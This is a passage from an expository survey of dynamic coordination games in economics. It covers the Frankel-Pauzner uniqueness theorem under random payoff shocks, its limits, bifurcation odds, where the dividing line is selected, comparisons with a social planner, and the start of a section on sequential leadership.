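If B is constant, a firm can be certain that every later chooser will pick L, because nothing will happen to change their minds. But if B moves at random, it may rise during the firm's lock-in period to a level at which the others do better with R whatever they expect one another to do, and the firm has to allow for this when it chooses. Frankel and Pauzner prove that even a remote possibility of this kind can rule out every equilibrium but one.

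They illustrate the argument with the price of oil. Manufacturing uses more energy than agriculture, so a high enough oil price makes agriculture the better choice for every worker, whatever the others do. Suppose that price is $1,000 a barrel, oil now costs $999, and everyone is in manufacturing. If the price never changed, they might all stay there forever. If it fluctuates, it could easily pass $1,000 before a worker who chooses today can choose again, and while it is above $1,000, other workers will be leaving for agriculture. Their departure would make manufacturing less productive, and oil is already very expensive, so she picks agriculture at $999. At $998, a worker who understands this expects others to pick agriculture whenever the price reaches $999, so she picks it too.

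The same reasoning works upwards from a very low price, say $1, below which manufacturing is best for everyone. In the illustration, the two chains of reasoning end at $50 and $10, so workers always pick agriculture above $50 and manufacturing below $10. Between those prices, their choice depends on how many workers each sector already has, but they can make only one choice for any given price and sector sizes.

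### The model and the theorem

The players have the same timing frictions and information as before, but B now follows a Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk. B is always moving, but it never jumps. Its change over s years has a normal distribution with mean μs and variance σ²s, where μ is the trend and σ the volatility, regardless of B's current value or past path. If μ is zero and σ is 0.5, B typically moves by about 0.5 in a year and about 5 in a century.

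B must also be able to reach both dominance regions. R is dominant for a player if it pays more on average over her lock-in period even when everyone else stays on L. With no trend, she expects B to average its current value, so in the running example the dominance regions still begin at 2 and −3. With a trend of 0.03 a year and r + k = 0.15, she expects B to average 0.2 more than it is today, so the boundaries move down to 1.8 and −3.2.

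This model has exactly one equilibrium (Frankel and Pauzner, Theorem 1). In it, players choose R whenever B is above a threshold Z(X) and L whenever B is below it. The threshold decreases in X because a larger share of R players makes R worthwhile at a lower B. The theorem requires only that R's advantage rise with both B and X, not that it be linear in them, as it is in the running example.

Players on the dividing line are indifferent, which is why Guimaraes and colleagues call the equilibrium "essentially" unique. This has no effect on the outcome, because B spends no measurable time exactly on the line. Each path of B leads to only one path of X. Nobody can predict the path of B, so the players' forecasts of X are still probabilities, but the current B and X fully determine those probabilities. Events that affect expectations but not payoffs, which economists call sunspots, cannot change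 the outcome.

### Working inwards from one side

The proof starts with the belief least favourable to R, which is that every later chooser will pick L. At r/k = 0.5 and with no trend, a player with this belief picks R if B is above 2 − 3X. This boundary also limits the path to L when payoffs are constant. To the right of it, where B is higher, a player picks R in any equilibrium.

A player exactly on the boundary is indifferent between L and R only if she is sure that all later choosers will pick L. But she now knows that they will pick R whenever the state is to the right of the boundary, and B will probably move the state there for at least some of her lock-in period. She therefore strictly prefers R, as does a player slightly to the left of the boundary. This gives a new boundary further left, and the same reasoning applies to it.

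A simplified version, with the cutoffs in B alone that the static method uses, shows how large the steps are. Suppose everyone is on L and later choosers will pick R only when B is above some cutoff, whatever X is. If B is now a distance d below the cutoff, the share of R players that a firm expects among the later choosers it meets is

F = ½e^(−λd), where λ = √(2(r + k))/σ.

With r/k = 0.5, F has a weight of 0.4 in the firm's decision, so R is worthwhile if B exceeds 2 − e^(−λd). We can start with a cutoff of 2, find the lowest B at which the firm picks R, use that as the next cutoff, and repeat. The table shows these steps for k = 0.1 and r = 0.05.

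| Rounds of elimination | Cutoff if σ = 0.5 | Cutoff if σ = 0.05 | Cutoff if B is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.45 | 1.84 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.72 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 1.49 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 2.00 |
| without limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Smaller shocks shorten each step of the elimination, but it still continues until the cutoff reaches 1, because F is one half at the cutoff however small σ is. If B is constant, a firm just below the cutoff stays below it, and the elimination never starts.

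Because cutoffs in B alone leave a gap, Frankel and Pauzner use boundaries that depend on X. These boundaries converge to a limit curve, and everyone must pick R to the right of it. Following the limit curve is also an equilibrium. On each boundary, a player is indifferent if she expects the others to follow the previous boundary, so on the limit curve she is indifferent if she expects them to follow the limit curve.

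### Closing the gap from the other side

We still have to show that players must choose L everywhere to the left of the limit curve. An ordinary elimination from the left would produce a second curve, perhaps of a different shape, and would not determine what players choose in the gap between the two curves. Frankel and Pauzner avoid the difference in shape by using copies of the limit curve, shifted sideways.

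The first copy starts so far to the left that L is dominant everywhere to the left of it. It then moves right in steps. At each step, it moves as far as it can while a player to the left of its new position, who expects the others to follow its old position, still has to pick L. It stops when a player who expects the others to follow its current position is indifferent at one or more points on it. If she strictly preferred L at every point, the copy could move further.

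Suppose the copy stopped 0.4 to the left of the limit curve, and the point of indifference was at X = 0.3 and B = −0.5. The limit curve would then pass through B = −0.1 at the same X. A firm choosing at the left point expects the others to follow the copy, while a firm choosing at the right point expects them to follow the limit curve.

Both firms face the same distribution of changes in B. The left firm starts on the copy and the right firm starts on the limit curve. Because the two curves have the same shape, any given path of changes, such as a rise of 0.2 followed by a fall of 0.6, makes the state cross the copy in the left firm's case exactly when it crosses the limit curve in the right firm's case. X therefore follows the same path in both cases. The only difference is that B is always 0.4 higher for the right firm, which makes R's advantage 0.4 greater at every moment. If the left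 firm is indifferent, the right firm must strictly prefer R. But every player on the limit curve is indifferent, so the gap of 0.4 cannot exist. The same argument rules out a gap of any other size.

This comparison requires each path of B to produce only one path of X. That is not obvious near the dividing line, where X rises on one side and falls on the other, so a tiny difference in position could send two paths in opposite directions. Frankel and Pauzner show that the line cannot shift too sharply as X changes. In the running example, a change of 0.1 in X moves the line by at most 0.5. A result they proved earlier with Burdzy then guarantees a single path of X for almost every path of B.

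Guimaraes and colleagues give a variant that runs the full elimination from both sides, leaving two limit curves, each of them an equilibrium. They then slide the right-hand curve leftwards until it lies wholly to the left of the other and just touches it. At the point of contact, a player who expects the others to follow the shifted curve expects at least as much R as under the left-hand curve, so she is at least willing to play R. A player at the same X on the original right-hand curve would face the same path of X with a higher B, so she would strictly prefer R. But players on that curve are indifferent, so the two curves must have been the same from the start.

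### Why the size of the shocks does not matter

The theorem holds for any positive σ, whereas there are many equilibria when σ is zero. Suppose σ is 0.05, k is 0.1 and B is now zero. The chance that B will reach 2 before a given player can next revise is about one in sixty million, yet there is still only one equilibrium. This is because a player at B = 0 only needs to consider what others will do at values of B close to the present one, where they in turn consider values slightly further away.

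Economists usually use a constant-payoff model to approximate a world in which payoffs change slowly. The model approximates the players' payoffs well but not the set of equilibria. Frankel and Pauzner therefore call their theorem for very small shocks a "negative robustness result". In Matsuyama's model of industrialisation, two countries with the same technology and starting point can develop differently because their people hold different expectations, but this is no longer possible once productivity fluctuates as the theorem requires. An economist who still wants to explain the difference by expectations has to say which of the theorem's conditions fails.

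### Which conditions can fail?

The existence of dominance regions is the condition most open to doubt in applications. Suppose B fluctuates but always stays between −1.5 and 0.5. Then, at r/k = 0.5 and X = 0.5, "everyone picks R from now on" and "everyone picks L from now on" are both equilibria, however much B moves within that range. Frankel and Pauzner cite models by Jess Benhabib, Roger Farmer and Jang-Ting Guo in which multiple equilibria survive random shocks because the shocks never make either action dominant. The same may be true of some products. For example, if a messaging service is worthless without other users, no improvement in its quality will make people join when they expect nobody else to.

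A dominance region on one side is still enough to determine play for some values of B. Burdzy and colleagues show that, if R is dominant at some value of B and revision opportunities are very frequent, players must choose R at every value that can be reached from there without leaving the range where R alone is risk-dominant. In the running example, if B can rise above 2 but never falls below −2.5, players must choose R whenever B is above −0.5. Below −0.5, elimination from the left cannot begin, because B never reaches a value where the other action is dominant.

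The shocks must also be persistent, meaning that today's B helps predict B in the near future. If nature drew a new B every minute from the same distribution, with a mean of zero, even a draw of 10 would not make R dominant, because B would change long before the player could revise her choice. B would average about zero over her lock-in period, so the game would have the same multiple equilibria as if B were constant at zero.

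How often B changes matters because X is changing too. Just to the left of the worst-case boundary, under the worst-case belief, everyone who can revise picks L, so X falls and the boundary value 2 − 3X rises. If B stays fixed for years at a time and then jumps by 0.1, it may never reach the boundary. Starting from X = 0.5 with k = 0.1, X falls to 0.45 within a year and the boundary moves 0.14 to the right, which is more than one jump can cover. The player then has no reason to expect anyone to choose R in the foreseeable future, and the elimination can stall.

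Brownian motion avoids this because over short intervals it moves much faster than X can. With σ = 0.5, the standard deviation of B's change over one day is about 0.026, while X can change by at most 0.0003. The process can also include large jumps, as the price of oil might, provided it also moves continuously in this way. Frankel and Pauzner note that their theorem covers this combination if the changes over successive intervals are independent and identically distributed. Guimaraes and colleagues credit Tijmen Daniëls with a uniqueness result for such processes in a 2009 model of speculative currency attacks.

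The share of a firm's meetings that are with firms choosing at the same time must also be negligible, which Frankel and Pauzner ensure by assuming continuous time and independent revision opportunities. Suppose instead that a fifth of all firms renew their software licences on the same day each year. Ignoring discounting, meetings with others in this group then make up 11 per cent of each member's meetings. If the behaviour of firms outside the group is held fixed, there is a range of B about 0.56 wide in which each member does best to choose R if the rest of the group chooses R, and L if the rest choose L.

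The players do not need to have the same tastes. Burdzy and colleagues show that their result holds approximately when most players have very similar tastes. In a 2017 paper summarised by Guimaraes and colleagues, Guimaraes and Pereira allow any finite number of types with different payoffs. They find that the equilibrium is still unique, with one decreasing dividing line for each type, as long as each type has dominance regions on both sides. Players need to track only the total number of players on R, not the number of each type, because all types revise at the same rate. The speed at which X changes therefore depends on X and on which types currently favour R.

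The assumption of strategic complementarity is harder to drop. In a 2006 model of currency attacks by Guimaraes, traders benefit from selling a currency when others sell it, but they also want to sell before the others do, so having more sellers does not always make selling more attractive. Guimaraes and colleagues noted in 2020 that the theorem does not cover this model. They also knew of no equivalent theorem for games with more than two actions, although researchers had extended both the constant-payoff approach and the private-signal approach to such games.

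### When payoffs drift back towards normal

Many economic variables tend to return to a normal level, and then the comparison of the two firms no longer holds. Suppose B tends to drift towards −0.3. The left firm, at −0.5, expects B to rise, and the right firm, at −0.1, expects it to fall. The left firm therefore expects the state to spend more time to the right of its own line than the right firm expects for its line, and so it expects more later choosers to pick R. This can make up for its lower B, so both firms may be indifferent and the gap between the lines does not have to close.

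The limiting cases avoid the problem. When either the shocks or the lock-in periods are very small, Frankel and Pauzner allow the trend to vary with the date and with B itself, and the pull towards normal can be arbitrarily strong relative to the volatility. In these cases, the events that matter happen so soon after a player's choice that B has no time to drift far. Burdzy and colleagues also allow B to be any smooth increasing function of a random walk, as long as it can still reach both dominance regions. This covers variables with natural bounds, such as prices and temperatures.

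*Shocks and Business Cycles* (Frankel and Burdzy, 2005) gives the fullest treatment of shocks and frictions of ordinary size. Frankel and Burdzy repair the proof by letting the shifted copy move over time. If B returns towards normal at 20 per cent a year, a difference of 0.4 between two starting values shrinks to about 0.15 after five years. They make the gap between the copy and the original curve shrink at the same rate. The two firms then expect the same path of X again, but B remains higher for the firm on the right, which restores the contradiction.

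The repair works only if the copy stays to one side of the original curve and never merges with it. With a permanent pull, the two would eventually merge however far apart they started. Frankel and Burdzy therefore assume that the pull dies out in the long run, although it can be arbitrarily strong for an arbitrarily long time before that. They place almost no restriction on seasonal variation in the trend or the volatility.

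This leaves out permanent mean reversion, which applied economists would most often assume. For that case, Frankel and Burdzy give an algorithm for computing the equilibria with the highest and lowest paths of X. If the two coincide, there is only one equilibrium. They report very few examples with more than one, even with strong mean reversion, which suggests that multiplicity is unusual but does not rule it out.

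A single equilibrium is harder to guarantee in static games with private signals. Frankel and Burdzy show that if players' prior beliefs about the payoff parameter have a single peak and their signals contain any noise, some payoffs produce several equilibria. The games differ because each generation of choosers in the dynamic game can follow a line slightly closer to the original than the previous generation's, while two players who move simultaneously cannot each follow a line closer to it than the other's.

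### When players choose how fast to switch

The same paper drops the assumption that revision opportunities arrive at a fixed rate. Frankel and Burdzy start from a 1992 model of business cycles by Peter Howitt and Preston McAfee, in which each firm has one job to fill. A firm can fill it sooner by advertising more, at a cost, and workers leave at a fixed rate. Selling goods is easier when more people are employed, so firms want to hire when they expect other firms to hire. The original model therefore has several equilibria, including some in which sunspots set off booms and recessions. Frankel and Burdzy object that there are countless possible sunspots, such as the daily high temperature in Mongolia, and no direct evidence that many firms base their plans on any of them.

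In the general model, a player on either action chooses the rate s at which she switches to the other, within fixed limits, and incurs a running cost that may depend on s and on X. If V is the gain from being on the other action, she chooses s to maximise sV minus this cost. The original timing friction is the special case in which any rate up to k is free and higher rates are impossible. A player then switches at rate k if V is positive and not at all if V is negative.

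V depends on how fast players switch, because the difference between being on R and being on L lasts only until a player on R would have moved to L or a player on L would have moved to R. Future differences are therefore discounted at r plus both switching rates. In the original model, only one of those rates is positive at any moment, so the discount rate is again r + k.

Frankel and Burdzy prove that the equilibrium remains unique, given dominance regions, strategic complementarity and their conditions on the shocks. In one of their computed examples, players can switch at any rate s up to 1, at a cost of s per year. Players on L move to R at full speed when B and X are high, and players on R move to L at full speed when both are low. In a zone between these regions, the gain from switching is smaller than the cost, so nobody moves. X can stay at 0.4 for a long time in this zone, so a unique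 equilibrium does not always bring the whole population to the same action. The zone disappears if everyone has to switch at some small minimum rate.

The theorem changes the explanation of recessions. When the benefit from others' employment is strong enough, a small bad shock can eliminate the economy's high-employment steady state. Employment then falls to a lower level, and a good shock of the same size does not reverse the fall. Recessions can still begin without any large visible cause, but in this equilibrium an economy in a steady state cannot enter one without a bad shock to payoffs. Models with multiple equilibria typically allow recessions to begin without such a shock.

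Frankel and Burdzy let the cost of switching depend on how many players are playing each action, but not on how many are switching at that moment, so their theorem does not cover Krugman's friction. Frankel and Pauzner had left open how shocks affect Krugman's model.

### Random shocks to the population itself

A similar effect occurs in mean-field games, in which each member of a very large population responds to the distribution of everyone's states. These games can also have several equilibria, and common noise, meaning random shocks that hit the whole population at once, can reduce them to one. In *Finite State Mean Field Games with Wright–Fisher Common Noise* (2021), Bayraktar, Cecchin and colleagues prove this for players who move among a finite number of states at rates they choose.

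With two states, the noise in the theorem would act on X and not on B. This noise follows a model of population genetics in which chance events change the shares of different types, and it fades as any share approaches zero. The theorem also requires a strong enough force pushing shares away from zero. The proof shows that the equation for the players' expected payoffs has a single smooth solution. Because it does not eliminate strategies step by step, it does not need strategic complementarity or dominance regions. Shocks to payoffs and shocks to the population can therefore each produce a unique equilibrium, but under different conditions.

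### How much must the players know?

Frankel and Pauzner acknowledge that their solution to the coordination problem has drawbacks. Players no longer have to guess which of several equilibria the others have in mind, but they have to make complicated calculations and trust the others to make them too. More importantly, in Frankel and Pauzner's view, players have to agree on fine details of the economy, including the structure of the shocks.

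The elimination can still work when players disagree about the trend. In the running example, players who think B rises by 0.03 a year place the start of R's dominance region at 1.8, while those who think it falls by 0.03 a year place it at 2.2. Disagreement about whether a dominance region exists is much more serious, because a player who thinks others see no such region cannot assume that they take even the first step of the elimination.

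In the limit of very small shocks, the position of the dividing line does not depend on the exact volatility or trend. Players can therefore disagree about both and still choose the same action, provided they all believe that the shocks are frequent and could eventually make either action dominant. But smaller shocks also require more rounds of reasoning. In the simplified elimination above, the cutoff comes within 0.01 of its final value after seven rounds when σ is 0.5, but takes more than forty when σ is 0.05. Few people reason through forty rounds of what others think others will do, and fewer would rely on strangers to do so.

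Players need this chain of reasoning only if they have to work out the answer from first principles. The elimination never removes an equilibrium, so a population that reached an equilibrium another way, perhaps through long experience of how others respond to changes in B, would have to be at the same one. The theorem is therefore more convincing for a market whose participants have seen B rise and fall many times than for a new technology where nobody has yet had to choose.

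## Which outcome is selected, and when does history still matter?

With randomly changing payoffs, a single line separates the states in which everyone picks R from those in which everyone picks L. The uniqueness proof does not show where this line is, but Frankel and Pauzner, and Burdzy and colleagues, locate it in two limiting cases, when lock-in periods are very short and when shocks are very small.

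A player exactly on the line is indifferent, so B must equal 2 − 5p for her. She can see X, so she knows what earlier choosers are playing. She also needs to know F, the share of R players among the later choosers she will meet, which depends on how play evolves from the line.

### Where does play go from the dividing line?

When the state is to the right of the line, everyone who can revise picks R. Only players on L switch, so X rises at rate k(1 − X). When the state is to the left, everyone who can revise picks L, so X falls at rate kX. Because the line slopes downwards, a rising X moves the state further to the right of it and a falling X moves it further to the left. Random movements of B push the state back and forth across the line for a while, but eventually the state gets so far from the line that it does not return before nearly everyone is on the same action. Burdzy and colleagues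 call this a bifurcation.

Burdzy, Frankel and Pauzner prove in *On the time and direction of stochastic bifurcation*, a mathematical companion to their economic paper, that the bifurcation happens almost at once if B moves little in the time that X takes to change. They also prove that it goes upward, towards all-R, with probability 1 − X, and downward, towards all-L, with probability X.

If 30 per cent of the population is on R when the state is on the line, play converges to all-R with probability 70 per cent. A smaller share on R makes all-R more likely because more L players are left to switch, so the share on R would rise faster than it would fall.

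The example of the engineering firms shows why the odds depend on the speeds. With k = 0.1 and r/k = 0.5, the dividing line for small shocks is B = −X, so any change in X moves the state away from the line by the same amount. At X = 0.3, this adds 0.07 a year to the state's distance from the line on the right-hand side and 0.03 a year on the left. If σ is 0.05 and the state is 0.001 to the right of the line, the chance that it never comes back is about 5.4 per cent. At the same distance to the left, the chance is about 2.4 per cent. Over very short intervals, the random movement of B is much larger than either trend, so the state is equally likely to be on either side. Each time it returns to the line, the odds are nearly the same because X has hardly changed. The odds of an upward rather than a downward bifurcation are therefore about 7 to 3, the ratio of the two speeds.

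Bass and Burdzy (1999), in *Stochastic Bifurcation Models*, study a simplified version in which both speeds are constant. The odds then equal the ratio of the speeds exactly, however large the noise. They also calculate that, if the speeds are a and b, the expected time until the state leaves the line for good is σ²/(2ab). For the firms, this is about seven months, compared with an average lock-in of ten years. With σ = 0.5, it is 60 years. X would change a great deal in that time, so the odds of 1 − X and X would not predict what a firm will face during its lock-in period.

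### Short lock-in periods

When revision opportunities are very frequent, the bifurcation comes so early in a player's lock-in period that nearly all the later choosers she meets choose after it. Either they all pick R, with probability 1 − X, or they all pick L. F is therefore 1 − X. The impatience ratio is close to zero, so earlier and later choosers have equal weight, and

p = X/2 + (1 − X)/2 = 1/2.

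The current state of play cancels out of the indifference condition, so a player on the dividing line is indifferent only if B = −0.5. The line is therefore vertical, and players choose the risk-dominant action. More precisely, Burdzy and colleagues prove that for any positive margin, if lock-in periods are short enough and the model's periods are shorter still, players must choose R when B is above −0.5 by more than the margin and L when it is below by more than the margin.

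When B crosses −0.5, everyone switches at their first opportunity. If opportunities come once a month on average and B stays on the new side, 95 per cent of the population will have had an opportunity to switch within three months. Models of adaptive players, by contrast, often select an outcome only after an extremely long time.

The table separates the two directions that play can take from the line.

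| State of play X | Chance that play runs to all-R | p if it does | p if it runs to all-L | Overall p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.50 | (cannot happen) | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0% | (cannot happen) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

X cancels out only because a higher X also makes a move towards R less likely, by just enough to offset the larger share of R players among earlier choosers. Guimaraes and colleagues point out that X's fast movement alone would not make it irrelevant, because a player's own next opportunity arrives just as fast. If she were certain that every later chooser would pick L, she would pick R only if B were above 2 − 2.5X, however short the lock-in. That threshold is 2 when everyone is on L and −0.5 when everyone is on R.

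At the two ends of the range, the direction is certain. The average is still one half because X moves more slowly as fewer players are left to switch, as it does on Matsui and Matsuyama's path from all-L to all-R.

### Why a vertical line is not enough for the proof

The dividing line becomes vertical in the limit, but elimination with vertical lines, which are cutoffs in B alone, leaves the gap between −1.75 and 0.75 calculated earlier. Elimination stops there because changes in X cannot move the state away from a vertical line, so there is no bifurcation and F stays at one half. R is exactly 1/4-dominant at B = 0.75, as is L at B = −1.75, meaning that one quarter is the lowest confidence at which the action is a best reply. With cutoffs in B alone, we can therefore prove only that players must choose an action when it is better than 1/4-dominant.

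Burdzy and colleagues use lines that lean slightly from vertical. For any fixed lean, if lock-in periods are short enough, X moves fast enough to carry the state away. From all-L, play can then only go up, so F is 1 instead of one half, and the elimination continues to −0.5.

The figure of one quarter also has a meaning outside the proof. Suppose players are very patient, but B fluctuates so much during one lock-in period that changes in X are negligible by comparison. F is then one half on any dividing line, and the formula for p puts the line at B = 0.75 − 2.5X, so history matters over a wide range of B. Patience alone does not guarantee that players choose the risk-dominant action, because B must also change slowly compared with the rate at which people revise.

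Players on one action may get revision opportunities more often than players on the other. Suppose players on L get them twice as often as players on R. If the state is on the line and X is 0.5, play moves to all-R with probability two-thirds. But if it does, a player who chose L can switch in half the time that a player on R would need if play went to all-L, so she loses less from having made the wrong choice. Burdzy and colleagues show that these two effects cancel, and with short lock-in periods the line stays at −0.5.

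### Small shocks and lasting frictions

Now let lock-in periods keep their length while the shocks to B become very small. The bifurcation is again almost immediate by comparison, so F is still 1 − X. An impatient player, however, gives more weight to earlier choosers. With the weights (k + r)/(2k + r) and k/(2k + r), p becomes

h = (k + rX)/(2k + r).

Players choose R when B is above the value at which R is exactly h-dominant, and L when B is below it. In the running example, that value is 2 − 5h. When r/k = 0.5, h is 0.4 + 0.2X, so players choose R when B > −X.

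With constant payoffs and the same impatience ratio, there were two equilibrium paths whenever B was between −3X and 2 − 3X, and the new line passes through this band.

| State of play X | Band with two paths if B is constant | Dividing line with very small shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.9 to 1.1 | −0.3 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −3 to −1 | −1 |

At every impatience ratio, the dividing line lies a fraction X of the way across the band from its left edge. A player at the left edge is indifferent if she is certain that everyone will pick R from now on, and a player at the right edge is indifferent if she is certain that everyone will pick L. A player on the dividing line assigns probability 1 − X to everyone picking R from now on and probability X to everyone picking L.

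The engineering firm, with B = 0 and X = 0.3, is to the right of the line, so it now definitely picks R, even though 70 per cent of its partners use L.

When B is between −1 and 0, the outcome depends on history. At B = −0.4, a population with 30 per cent on R moves to all-L, and one with 50 per cent on R moves to all-R. Matsui and Matsuyama's test selects neither outcome in this range, whereas with small shocks the outcome depends on the current state of play.

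A population that starts on L will switch to R when B rises above zero, but will not switch back until B falls below −1. With σ = 0.05 and no trend, it takes almost 900 years for the chance of such a fall to reach one half. The effect of history can therefore last longer than the lifetimes of the people involved, though it is not strictly permanent.

The width of the history-dependent range is 5r/(2k + r). It is 3.33 at r/k = 4, but only about 0.01 for players who can revise once a month on average and discount at 5 per cent a year. *Inertial Coordination Games* (2024), which studies players who learn privately about payoffs, describes models with switching frictions as predicting the risk-dominant action. That summary is fair when r/k is close to zero and B changes slowly compared with revisions, but it leaves out the effect of history when commitments are long and discounting is ordinary.

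At X = 0 the line touches the left edge of the band, so a population that is entirely on L begins to leave as soon as a complete move to R could be self-fulfilling. Guimaraes and colleagues describe a 2002 model by Frankel and Pauzner in which two groups bid for houses in a neighbourhood and each prefers to live among its own members. If one group owns all the houses and shocks are very small, the neighbourhood starts to change as soon as outsiders would outbid insiders on the assumption that the change will run its full course as fast as possible.

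### When payoffs are not linear in X

Random matching in pairs makes R's advantage rise in a straight line with X. Frankel and Pauzner allow other shapes. Let A(l, B) be R's advantage when a share l of the population plays R. With very small shocks, the dividing line at X is the value of B that solves

∫ w(l) A(l, B) dl = 0,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The weight w(l) is (l/X)^(r/k) for l below X and ((1 − l)/(1 − X))^(r/k) for l above X.

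The weight on each value of l depends on how long play takes to reach it from X, the current share on R. If play moves up from X, the share on L has shrunk to a fraction (1 − l)/(1 − X) of its starting value by the time the share on R reaches l. That fraction is e^(−ks), where s is the time elapsed, so raising it to the power r/k gives the discount factor e^(−rs). Values of l below X get their weights from the downward path in the same way. The weight is greatest at X and falls for values further away, which take longer to reach.

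Suppose players meet in groups of three. R gives a payoff of 3 + B if both partners also play R and B otherwise, while L always gives 1. R's advantage is B − 1 + 3l², where l is the share of the population playing R. At r/k = 0.5, the dividing line is at B = 0.31 when everyone plays L, 0.08 when half the population plays R, and −0.29 when everyone plays R. The line is curved because an extra R player increases R's advantage more when many others already play R.

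As r/k goes to zero, all the weights become equal and the line becomes vertical at B = 0. Players then choose as if every value of X from 0 to 1 were equally likely. This is the Laplacian action, which Matsui and Matsuyama's approach also selects for patient players. The result also holds when lock-in periods are short, even if the shocks are not small.

### Is the selected outcome the better one?

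At B = 0 with short lock-in periods, everyone in the running example ends up on R and earns 3 in each meeting, although they would each earn 4 if they were all on L. Players choose R because it is the better reply to the play they expect, and nobody gains by being the only one to stay on L.

Guimaraes and colleagues judge such outcomes against those a social planner would choose. The planner picks each player's action at her revision opportunities, but cannot make those opportunities come sooner, and aims to maximize the discounted sum of everyone's payoffs. They show that the planner's problem has the same form as a player's, with the same effective discount rate of r + k, except that the planner also counts the effect of each choice on other people.

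In the running example, one more R player raises the payoff of each R player she meets by 1 and lowers that of each L player she meets by 4. The net effect on others is X − 4(1 − X), or 5X − 4, which is negative when less than 80 per cent of the population is on R. Adding R's advantage for the player herself gives B − 6 + 10X, so the planner's line is B = 6 − 10h. With short lock-in periods, this line is at B = 1, where R becomes Pareto-dominant. When B is between −0.5 and 1, the players end up on R even though they would all be better off on L.

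With lasting frictions, the planner must also consider the losses from moving between outcomes. At r/k = 0.5, the planner's line is B = 2 − 2X. If everyone is on L and B is 1.5, the planner stays with L even though all-R would yield 4.5 instead of 4. During a move to R, players still on L would earn nothing whenever they met an R player, and these early losses outweigh the later gains.

How the players' thresholds compare with the planner's depends on who benefits from whom. In each of the following games, R's advantage is B − 2 + 5X, so players behave identically. Starting from all-L, they move to R when B exceeds 0 if r/k = 0.5, and when B exceeds −0.5 if lock-in periods are short. The planner's thresholds are quite different.

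| Game | R pays | L pays | Planner leaves all-L if B exceeds (r/k = 0.5) | With short lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 2 + B + X | 4(1 − X) | 2 | 1 |
| Two competing standards | 0.5 + B + 2.5X | 2.5(1 − X) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Manufacturing (R) and agriculture (L) | B + 5X | 2 | −2 | −3 |

The second game follows *QWERTY is efficient* (Guimaraes and Pereira, 2016), which studies a choice between two standards, L and R. Each becomes more useful by the same amount as its share of users grows, and R is intrinsically better by 0.5 + B. If everyone is on L, consumers begin to move once R's quality advantage exceeds 0.5, but the planner would wait until it exceeds 1. Consumers leave too early, if anything, because they ignore the harm their departure does to those still locked into L. So when they stay on L even though R is better, the planner would keep them there too, and staying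 is efficient.

This contradicts the usual story of the QWERTY keyboard, in which an accident of history traps typists with an inferior design. Guimaraes and colleagues also report a 2018 extension by Angeli in which consumers give too much weight to the present. These consumers put off switching because the costs come first, and this delay can be efficient because it counteracts the tendency to switch too soon.

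The conclusion depends on the two standards having equally strong network effects. By contrast, a worker who moves from agriculture to manufacturing helps others and harms nobody. At r/k = 0.5 and B = −1, workers stay in agriculture and earn 2, although a complete move would eventually give each of them 4 and the planner would start it at once. Evidence that people stay with the less productive option is therefore not enough to show whether they are wrong to do so, because an economist also has to know how much each option's users gain from one another.

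Guimaraes and colleagues find a similar trap in a simplified version of Levin's 2009 model of discrimination. People decide whether to pay for training, and employers judge them by an imperfect test and the share of skilled people in their group. In one example, every skilled person passes the test, but so do 10 per cent of the unskilled. If hardly anyone in the group has skills, employers attribute a pass to luck, which reduces the reward for training. If the reward for someone known to be skilled is 1, people in a wholly unskilled group will pay at most 0.46 for training, although it would be efficient to pay up to 0.67. In a wholly skilled group, they will pay up to 0.57. Discrimination can therefore persist inefficiently even when the test is quite accurate.

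The odds of moving up or down also affect what a government should do in a recession. In a 2018 model by Guimaraes and Machado, a firm's investment raises demand for other firms' goods, so firms invest too little. The best subsidy is a constant share of the investment cost, in slumps and booms alike. Getting firms to invest is harder in a slump, when no firm wants to go first, but firms' optimism exactly offsets this difficulty. When hardly any firms are investing, a firm on the dividing line expects investment to rise, since it has almost no room to fall. In a boom, a firm on the line expects investment to fall. If firms instead always held the most optimistic belief or always the most pessimistic one, as they could in the model without shocks, the best subsidy would be larger in slumps.

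Guimaraes and Pereira (2014), in *Coordination with timing frictions and payoff heterogeneity*, examine two groups with different tastes, again with very small shocks. The groups follow the same dividing line for some values of X unless their tastes are far apart, which means that their values of B differ by more than 2 with the running example's complementarity and r/k = 0.5. The planner would have them act alike over an even wider range and would give less weight to intrinsic quality. People in this model follow the majority too little because they ignore how much the majority gains from their company, whereas people tend to copy too much in models where they copy others because they think the others know something.

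In *Who matters in dynamic coordination problems?*, Guimaraes and Jardanovski let people differ in how strongly they affect others, how strongly others affect them and how often they can revise their choices. The equilibrium is still unique, but it can at times leave the economy stuck at inefficiently low output. The best subsidy compensates each person for the current effect of her choice on others, regardless of how long she will be locked in.

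## Can a few players coordinate because they move at different times?

No single player in a large population can influence what later choosers do, but with only two firms, each sees the other's choice before making its own. If one firm switches to R, it will probably still be on R when the other next chooses, which makes R more attractive to the other firm. The forward effect therefore depends partly on a firm's own action, so one firm may be able to lead the other out of a bad equilibrium.

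Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner published an early version of this argument in 1985. In their model, as Ambrus and Ishii describe it, the firms in an industry decide in a fixed order whether to move to a more efficient standard. Each firm makes one public decision.

Suppose two firms are on L in the running example and B is 1.5. If the first moves to R, the second earns 4.5 by following and nothing by staying, so it follows. If the first stays, the second earns 4 by staying and 3.5 by moving, so it stays too. The first firm therefore earns 4.5 by moving and 4 by staying, so it moves. With more firms, the last one follows if all the others have moved. The second-to-last firm knows this, so it moves if all the firms before it have, and so on back to the first. At B = 0, both firms prefer L, and by the same reasoning two firms on R move to L.

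Firms in this model cannot reverse a decision, so a leader need not fear that her follower will later switch back. Nobody can punish her for moving, either. Most later papers examine whether leading still works when players can change their actions repeatedly.

### Taking turns with identical interests

In Lagunoff and Matsui's model, two players take turns revising their actions forever, one in odd periods and the other in even periods. Both earn a payoff in every period. The main assumption is that the players have identical interests, so any pair of actions gives both the same payoff, apart from differences in the units or zero point.

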